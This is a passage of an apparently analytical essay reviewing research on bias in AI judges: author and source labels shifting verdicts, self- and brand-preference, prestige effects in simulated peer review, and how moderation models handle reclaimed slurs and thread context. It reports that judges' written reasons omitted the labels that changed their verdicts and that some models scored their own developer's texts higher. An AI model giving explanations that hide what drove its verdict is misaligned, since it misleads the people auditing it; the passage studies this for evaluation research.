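| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over LLM | +4 | +16 | +6 | +22 |
| Human over unknown | +7 | +14 | +3 | +6 |
| LLM over unknown | +4 | +4 | +5 | +5 |

With GPT-4o, the label "a human expert in the field" beat "an unknown source" by 18 points on the Reddit questions. Marioriyad and colleagues interpret these results as a hierarchy, from expert to human to LLM to unknown. The evidence for the bottom of that hierarchy is weak. A 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts in 100, which wouldn't be statistically significant even if no other verdicts changed. It is somewhat credible because the shift is in the same direction in all four columns. The paper describes its measure as the share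 of verdicts that flip, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in the formula, so the true flip rate could be higher.

The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. None of the reasons mentioned a label, although the labels had evidently changed some verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues call the explanations unfaithful, which seems right, with two qualifications. Most verdicts probably didn't depend on the labels, so in those cases there was no label effect to mention. The output format also put the verdict before the reason, which makes the reason a justification after the fact. Still, someone auditing a judge by reading its explanations would have found no trace of the problem. DeepSeek's open references to Chinese nationality seem to be the exception, perhaps because nationality can pass for a reason in a political argument, while "a human wrote it" can't in a comparison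 of stories.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested whether people would do the same. They asked 556 people and 13 models to pick which of two passages better fitted a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and the other was GPT-4's version in the same style. The study used 30 of these styles. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

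| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 points and models' judgments by 34.3. The human-author label also named Queneau, so some of the shift could reflect respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with models, but not with people, using only the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The effect was about as large, which rules out that explanation for the models.

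Everything needed to judge whether a passage fits a style is in the passage, so being told who wrote it should not have changed the models' verdicts. Human readers showed the same bias, but less strongly.

One machine label, the judge's own, raises scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To exclude the effect of writing style, they had the judges rate sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Who had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points. When the judges rated research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by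 about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score.

### Current models, and effects that change with the document

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports the most recent of these tests, run in October 2026 on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov, an economist, asked each model to rate the writing in four of his own unpublished documents from 0 to 10. Only the file name changed. It was either Document.md or the same name with "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini" added. Each model rated each version 152 times. A second study used 90 texts written by the three developers' models, with two more file names and 12 ratings per version.

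| Average effect, in points out of 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI names against "Sergey" or no name, human-written texts | -0.09 | +0.12 | -0.20 |
| "Chen" against "Sergey", human-written texts | 0.00 | -0.05 | -0.05 |
| AI names against human names, AI-written texts | -0.11 | -0.12 | -0.13 |

These effects are small. There is almost no penalty for "Chen", which is evidence against a general penalty for Chinese names in current models, though "Sergey" isn't a neutral comparison in an English-language setting. We can infer little from this about how those models would judge a Chinese author's statement on Taiwan. The DeepSeek result, which would be a fall of about 2.4 points on this scale, came from a very different test. Here, the file name suggests a surname rather than a nationality, the documents are about things like junior chess in Wales, and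 the question is about writing quality.

Some individual documents showed much larger effects than the averages. Gemini scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.24 points higher when told "Chen" wrote it than when told "Sergey" did, and scored a book extract 0.35 points lower. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, and the book extract 0.56 points lower.

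Popov measured how much of the label effect carries over from one document to the next. Suppose each label adds a fixed amount to every document's score, plus a further amount that depends on the document. The persistent share is the part of the variance that comes from the fixed amounts:

$$\text{persistent share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{label}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{label}} + \sigma^2_{\text{label} \times \text{document}}}$$

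For Sonnet on the human-written texts, the two standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.22, so the share is about $0.012 / (0.012 + 0.048)$, or 20%. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 19%. On the 90 AI-written texts, the share was 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 18% for Sonnet and 63% for Gemini. An operator could therefore correct much of the bias in GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini by adding a constant for each label, but most of Sonnet's bias would remain.

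A label's effect also depends on how it reaches the judge. The service Popov used strips file names from uploads, so he had to put the name in the prompt. In that setup, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In Claude's own software, the name made almost no difference when he pasted the text (5.57 and 5.58), and it lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49 when he uploaded a real file. This comparison covered only one document and one model, but it is a reason to be careful about applying any figure in this section to a system that delivers text differently.

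### Institutional prestige in simulated peer review

A university's name is more tempting to rely on, because it is some evidence of an author's resources and training. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and February 2025. They took ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the authors with invented ones, combining 40 names with four universities. Two were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and the other two were less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The model played an editor and then a specialist reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

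Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant increase. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less, but a less prestigious affiliation hurt women's results more than men's. The gap between men and women in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

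These estimates are less certain than the number of responses suggests. Thousands of responses about the same ten papers give a precise estimate for those ten, but Popov's results suggest that another ten might give a noticeably different one. The papers were also good enough for *PNAS*, so few of them were near the point where a 1% lower score would change a decision. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker submissions, which is plausible but untested here.

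Naming any author had a bigger effect than naming a less favored university. The judges recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when an author was named. Popov likewise found that text with a human name tended to do better than text with no name, and "unknown source" ranked last in *The Silent Judge*. A missing label evidently affects these judgments, so a journal that hid some authors' names and not others would create a new bias.

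### What happens inside the judge

Most of these experiments only compare inputs with outputs, but Xu and colleagues also looked at what changes inside the model. Two of their seven cues concern who wrote the answer. One is the "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" prefix, and the other is a note that the answer came from a member of a well-regarded or badly regarded group, such as "an extremist". The rest include claims about what earlier reviewers thought and whether someone had revised the answer.

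In all seven judges tested, bad cues about who wrote the text lowered scores more than good cues raised them. For Llama-3.1-8B, "GPT-2:" lowered scores by 0.38 points on average across nine benchmarks, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. The unfavourable group labels lowered scores by 0.94 points, and by about 2 points on a benchmark about social stereotypes.

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, with and without a cue, and subtracted one from the other. For a given type of cue, the differences pointed in similar directions, and the pattern became clearer in later layers. They then took the main direction $v$ and added some multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ during a run:

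$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, answers without a cue scored lower, as if they had one. With a negative $\alpha$, answers with an unfavourable cue returned almost to their original scores. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the right one, but still much more than a random direction. So the cues seem to act partly through a shared mechanism and partly through separate ones.

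The penalty behaves like a component that researchers can add or remove without changing the answer, which makes it harder to argue that the judge has simply reassessed the answer in light of its source. This evidence falls short of proof, because Xu and colleagues calculated the directions only from cases where the score had moved by at least two points. They also claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether the model normally uses it.

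A simple classifier given only the judge's hidden state could predict which answers the judge would mark down because of a cue. On three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, its AUC was 0.82 (chance is 0.5), compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read the text. This may be useful in practice, but it requires access to the judge's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

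### When the source is evidence

Howell and colleagues argue that prestige can't have been useful information in their experiment, because the papers were identical. I don't think that follows. The experimenters knew the papers were identical, but the judge saw one version at a time. A reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether the authors ran their experiments carefully, and an affiliation might be evidence of that.

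Bayes' rule shows when a source should count. Assuming that the evidence in the text is equally reliable whoever wrote it, the odds that a claim is true are

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{source, text})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{source, text})} = \frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{source})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{source})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{false})}$$

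Suppose an expert's claims are right 90% of the time and a stranger's 60%. If the text gives no support for a claim, the judge has only the source to go on and should trust the expert more. But if the text contains a calculation that the judge can check, and only one wrong claim in a thousand would pass, then a claim that passes is 99.99% likely to be right if it comes from the expert and 99.93% if it comes from the stranger, so the source hardly matters.

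A judge that used labels as evidence would react to them most when it couldn't check the text. The date labels in *The Silent Judge* fit this pattern fairly well. GPT-4o's preference for a text "written in 2025" over one from 1950 was 30 points for factual answers, which can go out of date, and 16 for stories. But human and machine labels had far more effect on stories than on factual answers, even though a story has no hidden fact that the author's identity could be evidence of. That looks like prejudice about who writes well, and it is the clearest sign in these experiments that the judges aren't just weighing credibility.

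Authorship can also change what a text means, as it does with reclaimed slurs, and then hiding it would make the judge worse.

### Hiding the source

The obvious remedy is to remove the label when the question is about the text itself, such as whether the prose is clear or the proof is valid. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding, and cite research in which instructions to be fair had only superficial or unstable effects. They add that a language model is easier to blind than a human reviewer, because a model receives only the text it is given, while a human may recognise a colleague's work.

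Their own preparations suggest otherwise, because GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers before they altered the titles and abstracts. Current models are much better at this. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of research papers published after its training data ended, and the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It did best on people who have published a lot, so blinding may protect unknown authors better than famous ones. Rewriting a text with AI hid its author only partly.

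A judge that can name an author on request may not do so while scoring, and doing so may not change the score. But Popov's second study gives some reason to worry. When the file name was neutral, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own developer's model 0.34 points too high, Gemini 4 Argon scored those from its own developer's model 0.55 too high, and Sonnet scored those from its own developer's model 0.28 too low. These figures allow for the quality of each developer's texts and the strictness of each judge. Putting the judge's own brand in the file name of such a text, instead of a rival's, added 0.02 points for Sol and 0.16 for Gemini, so removing the label would fix only the smaller part of the problem for those two judges. Chae and colleagues found no such self-preference in blind ratings after allowing for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But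 their story ingredients contained no writing by the models, so the judges had much less to recognise.

The University of Zurich article suggests running the same question with and without the source and comparing the answers. This takes little effort and would have immediately revealed the effect in the Taiwan case. Detecting smaller effects requires repeated runs, since Sonnet's scores for an identical prompt varied by half a point or more in either direction. The effect also depends on the document, so finding none in one text doesn't rule it out in another.

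When the source's credibility matters, an operator can have the judge score the text without seeing the source, then ask it in a separate prompt how much the source should change a reader's confidence in claims the text doesn't support. The source can then affect only the second answer, and reviewers can see how much it counted.

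## Reclaimed slurs, where the speaker's group changes the meaning

Hiding the author makes a judge fairer when the author's identity is irrelevant, but the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking. A judge that gives every speaker the same verdict will therefore be wrong about some of them, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that judges treat the same text differently depending on who wrote it. If the judge flags every slur, it will block members of the groups that rules against slurs are meant to protect.

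### One text, two speakers

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker matters. They selected 109 tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. Each tweet used a slur without obvious hostility, but Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier, scored it as highly toxic. They then replaced the slur in each tweet with each of eight terms for LGBTQ+ people in turn.

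Six transgender and non-binary people labelled the texts, with two labellers for each. They judged every text twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then assuming an outsider wrote it. They marked 15.5% of the texts as harmful if written by a group member and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

These figures limit how accurate a judge can be without knowing the speaker. If both percentages covered exactly the same texts, the label would change with the speaker for at least 67% of them (82.4 minus 15.5). A judge that can't see the speaker would give both versions of such a text the same verdict and get one wrong, so at most about two-thirds of its verdicts could be right. A rule that ignored the text and flagged every outsider but no group member would be right about 83% of the time.

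But part of the gap comes from the labellers' instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave them a definition of harm with eleven criteria, nine of which applied only to speakers outside the group. One of those nine was using a slur pejoratively. A labeller who followed the definition would therefore often have had to label a post as harmless when a group member used a slur to insult someone.

The researchers then tested Perspective API, Detoxify and three language models that are now long out of date: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They reported precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the judge flags. F1 combines the two:

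$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. It doesn't count harmless texts that a judge correctly leaves unflagged, so it depends on which label the judge is meant to detect and how common that label is.

The table shows how the language models did on texts by group members under two conditions. In the first, the prompt included no information about the author. In the second, it identified the author as a group member and included four worked examples with explanations.

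| Model | Precision, speaker not stated | Recall, speaker not stated | Precision, speaker and examples | Recall, speaker and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 19% | 90% | 40% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 65% | 32% | 28% |

Without information about the speaker, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were barely more precise than a judge that flagged everything, which would have had a precision of about 15.5%. Stating the speaker's group without the worked examples didn't help Llama 2, and its F1 went from 0.31 to 0.30. Adding the examples raised its F1 to 0.53, but even then six out of ten texts it flagged were harmless.

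Stating the speaker's group raised GPT-3.5's F1 on outsiders' texts from 0.72 to 0.81, but flagging every one of those texts would have scored about 0.90.

The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur was used. Without information about the speaker, the choice among the eight terms explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% in the human labels.

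Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 texts whose wording, according to both labellers, showed that the author belonged to the group. One template, for example, includes "some of us". The language models' precision on these texts was only 5 to 8% when the prompt didn't state the speaker, and the researchers conclude that the models fail to use such cues. But precision would be low here in any case, because so few of the texts were harmful. The recall figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of this set and 84% of the group members' texts overall. It was far too strict in both cases, but apparently less so when the wording showed that the speaker belonged to the group.

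### How far community members agree

Dorn's labellers mostly agreed with each other about texts from group members, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. A later study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), found much less agreement. Its title abbreviates "if you know, you know". Members of the relevant communities, drawn from organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, labelled 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word (a sexist insult that many women have reclaimed).

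For each post, they assumed the author belonged to the group and said whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author was a group member, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on whether the use was reclaimed, with pride and camaraderie combined. Alpha is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two labellers and missing answers.

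| Slur | Labellers | Would report a group member | Would report an outsider | Agreement on reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 28.8% | 56.5% | 0.096 |
| b-word | 9 | 40.7% | 56.3% | 0.211 |
| n-word | 6 | 24.2% | 54.3% | -0.025 |

The labellers were more willing to report outsiders for all three slurs, and this time they weren't following a definition that required it. This is good evidence that the verdict should change with the speaker. The gaps are much smaller than Dorn's 67 points, though, perhaps because some of these posts were openly hostile and people would report them whoever wrote them.

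The labellers all agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed in only 11 to 13% of posts. For the n-word, they called the use reclaimed in 73% of their answers, but six people who each guessed "reclaimed" at random 73% of the time would have agreed about as often.

Some of the disagreement arises because the labellers saw only the text. Chance and colleagues describe two people who read a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. A profile or a thread might have settled which reading was right. Other disagreements would remain, because people differ over who may use a word. One trans interviewee thought the f-slur belonged to gay men who aren't trans, and so didn't regard it as an in-group word for themselves.

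Chance and colleagues conclude that labels from community members aren't enough to create a reliable standard. That is a fair reading of these data, although 21 untrained labellers can't show how much a whole community disagrees. Dorn's labellers may have agreed more because they had a detailed definition and because their texts all came from tweets the researchers had picked as probably harmless.

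Agreement also varies with the language and the word. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition on detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. People from inside and outside the community labelled posts in three languages, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Some Italian forms were easy to classify. For example, one respelled slur for gay men appeared 32 times in the test data, always in a reclaimed sense.

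Only some posts, therefore, have a single correct label. The share of labellers who call the slur in a post reclaimed is a better target for a judge than the majority vote, which gives the same label whether the labellers split four to two or all agree.

### Nine systems on the same 300 posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used these posts to test possible replacements for Perspective API, which is about to close. It compared four moderation systems with four general-purpose language models, using Perspective as a baseline. Most of the models date from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

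The correct answer for each post was the majority vote on whether the use was reclaimed. Anything that the majority called neither pride nor camaraderie counted as derogatory. Most of the moderation systems can't answer that question directly, so Chance and Chang had to convert their outputs:

| System | Output | Counts as "derogatory" if |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat | A label, requested in the prompt | The model answers "derogatory" |
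| ShieldGemma | Probability that the text breaks a written policy | The probability is above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a type of hazard | The verdict is unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a user's request is harmful | The answer is yes |
| Perspective API | Score for attacks on identity | The score reaches 0.7 |

The fourth moderation system was OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. Its place in the comparison is hard to interpret because Chance and Chang describe it as a service that returns scores but also report labels and written reasons from it.

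The systems' overall agreement with the majority vote was poor, with kappas between -0.10 and 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have matched the majority vote on about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. Purpose-built moderation systems had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models.

WildGuard did worst. It flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, along with nearly all the derogatory ones, so its F1 for identifying reclaimed posts was 0.

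The conversion isn't really a fair test of whether these systems understand reclaimed language. A post can use a slur in a friendly way and still be unsafe for another reason, such as a threat, and the conversion would count a correct warning as a misreading of the slur. Also, WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to a chatbot, but the posts are standalone remarks. Chance and Chang acknowledge both problems and say that their results don't show the systems failing at their intended jobs.

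The conversion is more reasonable as a test of what would happen on a platform, because an operator who filters posts with WildGuard would remove a flagged reclaimed post whatever the flag was supposed to mean. Llama Guard 3's errors are harder to excuse, because it nearly always gave hate as the hazard, for reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a proud use of a slur doesn't do.

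A less obvious problem is that the labellers had to assume the author belonged to the group, but neither the basic prompt for the language models nor the inputs to the moderation systems included this assumption. A model that allowed for an author outside the group could therefore disagree with the labels without misunderstanding the text.

The results were worst for the n-word, where Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.04 and every other system had a kappa of zero or below. Chance and Chang argue that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. The kappas can't establish this, because they measure agreement with the labellers' majority vote, and the labellers agreed with each other no better than chance. If the votes on a post are close to random, the majority is too, and even an ideal judge would have a kappa near zero.

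Totals are better evidence than the kappas, since they don't require a correct label for each post. Chance and colleagues found that Perspective gave every post containing the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40. On average, its scores differed by 0.42 from the share of labellers who would report the post if a group member had written it, but by only 0.14 from the share who would report it if an outsider had. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. For the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to the labellers' answers about group members (0.18 against 0.22). So the disadvantage for Black users looks real, at least with Perspective, even though the kappas measure it poorly.

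### Telling the judge that reclaimed use is allowed

One remedy is to add an exception for reclaimed slurs to the judge's instructions, which Chance and Chang call steering. This can't work on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard as tested, because the output format of those systems didn't vary with the prompt. ShieldGemma is given its policy as ordinary text each time it judges a post, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy.

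ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This looks like a success, but the scores behind it tell a different story:

1. ShieldGemma gives each post a probability of breaking the policy, and anything above 0.5 counts as derogatory.
2. With the added statement, the probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.
3. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would typically drop to 0.47 and change to "reclaimed", while one that had scored 0.80 would drop to 0.67 and stay "derogatory".
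4. Some derogatory posts just above 0.5 also crossed the line, so the system became more likely to miss real abuse.
5. Because most of the posts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, a general reduction in scores corrected more labels than it spoiled.

F1 can rise this way without any improvement in telling the two uses apart. Because 59% of the posts are reclaimed, a judge that labeled posts at random would have a precision of about 59%, however many it called reclaimed. Its recall would equal the share it called reclaimed. Raising that share from 36% to 70% would raise its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, the same improvement that ShieldGemma showed. A judge that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74.

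ShieldGemma's scores weren't random, and the larger average drop for reclaimed posts might suggest that it learned something from the new statement. But the difference varied by slur. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones). For the b-word, scores dropped more for derogatory posts (0.05 against 0.02). The overall difference must come mainly from the f-word, and partly from the three slurs' different mixes of reclaimed and derogatory posts. Comparing the AUC before and after the change would show whether the scores separated the two uses any better. If they didn't, the operator could have got much the same result by raising the threshold.

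The general-purpose models received a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The definitions may not have caused the improvements, because the new prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. That assumption made the models' question match the one the labellers had answered, and it would make a model more likely to answer "reclaimed", which was usually correct for the n-word.

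The models' written reasons changed more clearly than their verdicts. The models began to use words from the definitions, whichever label they had chosen. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. These explanations mostly repeated the policy, but a moderator reading them might think the model had applied it carefully.

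Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the contextual judgement that reclaimed language requires. That conclusion seems too strong for an experiment that tested one set of definitions on fairly old models. Dorn tested three even older models, and worked examples helped two of them considerably more than stating the speaker's group did. Chance and Chang list examples from the community among the methods they haven't tried.

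### When the platform doesn't know who is speaking

All of this assumes that someone can tell the judge which group the speaker belongs to. A platform usually can't, because most people don't state their race or sexuality when they open an account, and many would have good reasons to refuse if asked.

Profiles are the easiest substitute to obtain, and the MultiPRIDE competition tested them. Teams classified Italian and Spanish tweets first from the text alone and then with the author's biography added. Of the 24 systems that can be compared, including the organisers' baselines, 15 did worse with the biography. The largest improvement in F1, averaged over both labels, was about 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues had expected biographies to help, because reclamation depends so much on who is writing. Several teams blamed the content of the biographies, which often consisted of phrases like "Music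 lover". The result is evidence that a biography is a poor guide to group membership, but it does not show how much reliable information about membership would help.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to guess from each tweet and biography whether the author was part of the LGBTQ+ community or in solidarity with it. They trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with a slur classifier. In development tests, the combined model's F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier given the same text. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the guesses brought no measurable benefit.

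Guesses about writers' identities could do real harm, however. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn about privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and say they used the guesses only to train the model. A platform that routinely made such guesses would hold a record of its users' probable sexuality, which could leak or reach a hostile government. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting writers' identities at all, because it supports surveillance.

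Asking users to declare their group avoids the guessing but invites false claims. Dorn's percentages allow a rough estimate of the effect. If every claim were true, 15.5% of the texts with slurs from self-declared members would be harmful. If a tenth of the claims were false, the figure would be about 22%, and if half were false, about 49%. The actual harm from false claims would probably be greater, since people who lie about their identity to use slurs are likely to write worse things than Dorn's templates.

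Even verifying a speaker's identity wouldn't settle every case, because group members sometimes use slurs to insult each other. Chance and Chang point out that this differs from an attack by an outsider. A blanket exemption for members would leave the targets of those insults unprotected.

Another approach is to look for evidence of reclaimed use in the post, which requires no record of anyone's identity. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, already has a rule that allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the intent is clear, according to its *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). Such evidence is often available. In more than half of Dorn's texts, both labellers thought the wording alone showed that the author belonged to the group.

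The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed by mistake and restored only after the Board asked about them. In one, a Greek drag queen described their own walk and clothes with a slur equivalent to the f-word. In another, a video in Hindi told the story of a nineteenth-century Dalit revolutionary whose name included a caste slur that Dalits have reclaimed. Four of the five posts were in languages other than English. The Board chose these cases, so they don't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, and human reviewers may have made some of them.

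Meta now also lets users add context when they appeal a removal, though the Oversight Board says Meta didn't specify which countries and languages have the feature. In an earlier case about Arabic slurs, the Board considered the user's statement that the post aimed to reclaim the words. Such explanations can be false too, but a reviewer can check them against the post, while no one can check a declared sexuality. Appeals put the burden on people whose speech was acceptable in the first place, and their posts may stay down while they wait.

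Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only for categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending the rest to human reviewers. A judge could help decide which posts need review by estimating how many community members would report a post if it came from a group member, and how many would if it came from an outsider. The platform could leave the post up if both estimates were low and remove it if both were high, without knowing anything about the author. Only posts where the estimates differed, or where the community was split in both cases, would need human review. Many posts containing the n-word could fall into this group, since the labellers would have reported 24% of posts from group members and 54% from outsiders.

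## Preceding comments and retrieved documents placed around a message

The message being answered, called the parent comment, can also change what a reply means, whoever wrote it. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but not as an answer to someone asking for the title of a film. We need to measure how often people change their judgments when the parent comment is included before we can say how often a reward model's or safety classifier's output should change.

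### How often the thread changes a human verdict

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Three people in each group rated each comment. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. That is too few to show whether context makes raters harsher or more lenient, since 13 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. The researchers also collected ratings for 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it. Raters labelled 0.6% toxic without context and 1.5% with it, which is much better evidence that context made these raters harsher.

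For news comments, toxicity ratings fell more often than they rose when raters saw the parent comment. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had five new people rate each of 10,000 comments with its parent, after crowd workers had rated the comments alone. The share of raters who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. Some of these changes would have happened without any context, because the raters were different. The Wikipedia study found the opposite trend, although Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with it.

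The largest effect comes from Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers from the same pool label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the earlier tweets in the thread and once without. The share labelled abusive was 18% without the thread and 10% with it. Much of the difference seems to involve swearing. The correlation between containing a profanity and being labelled abusive was 0.77 for tweets seen alone and 0.39 for tweets seen in context. In one example, a user swears and says they are hanging up, which looks aggressive alone but continues another user's joke about an angry phone call.

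Menini and colleagues also found that when raters saw the earlier tweets in a thread, they labelled fewer tweets abusive in longer threads. They labelled 12% abusive when there was one earlier tweet, 10% when there were two to five, and 6% when there were more. Part of this trend is unrelated to seeing the thread, because tweets from longer threads got fewer abusive labels even when raters saw them alone (20%, 18% and 14%). But context also seems to matter more in longer threads, since it reduced the number of abusive labels by 42% in the shortest threads and 56% in the longest.

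Human labels also change when the context doesn't justify it. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 tweets in Menini's data, about one in eight, whose label changed when raters saw the thread. One of the three researchers read them all and judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases. In 21%, the raters had made a mistake when they saw the tweet alone, and in 10% they made one when they saw the thread, possibly because it misled them. The other 14% were too unclear to call. The unclear cases and the mistakes on the tweet alone, together 35% of the changes and about 5% of all the tweets, had little to do with context. These figures rest on one person's judgement, but they give a rough idea of how noisy the human labels are.

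### Why the studies point in opposite directions

Menini and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Wikipedia study to its different website, shorter context and small sample. Much of the disagreement may have a simpler explanation: very few of the Wikipedia comments initially looked toxic, so context could change few labels from toxic to non-toxic. The table combines the published counts to show how often each initial label changed.

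| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when seen alone | 11 | 1,472 |
| Of these, harmless in context | 4 (36%) | 871 (59%) |
| Harmless when seen alone | 239 | 6,546 |
| Of these, toxic in context | 9 (3.8%) | 199 (3.0%) |

In both studies, only 3 to 4% of the comments that looked harmless alone were judged toxic in context, while those that looked toxic alone were far more likely to change label. If the Wikipedia labels had changed at the same rates as the Twitter labels, about seven comments would have changed label in each direction, which is close to the nine and four that Pavlopoulos and colleagues counted. Rating errors exaggerate the pattern somewhat, since a comment that raters wrongly call toxic will usually get the right label when rated again.

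The samples and instructions probably matter as well. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only 38% of the abusive tweets in their original collection, against 55% of the others, because users had deleted tweets and Twitter had suspended accounts. The worst abuse was presumably the most likely to disappear, leaving a larger share of banter. The Wikipedia raters had to say whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added this question because people were ignoring long contexts, but it may also have encouraged raters to look for hostility.

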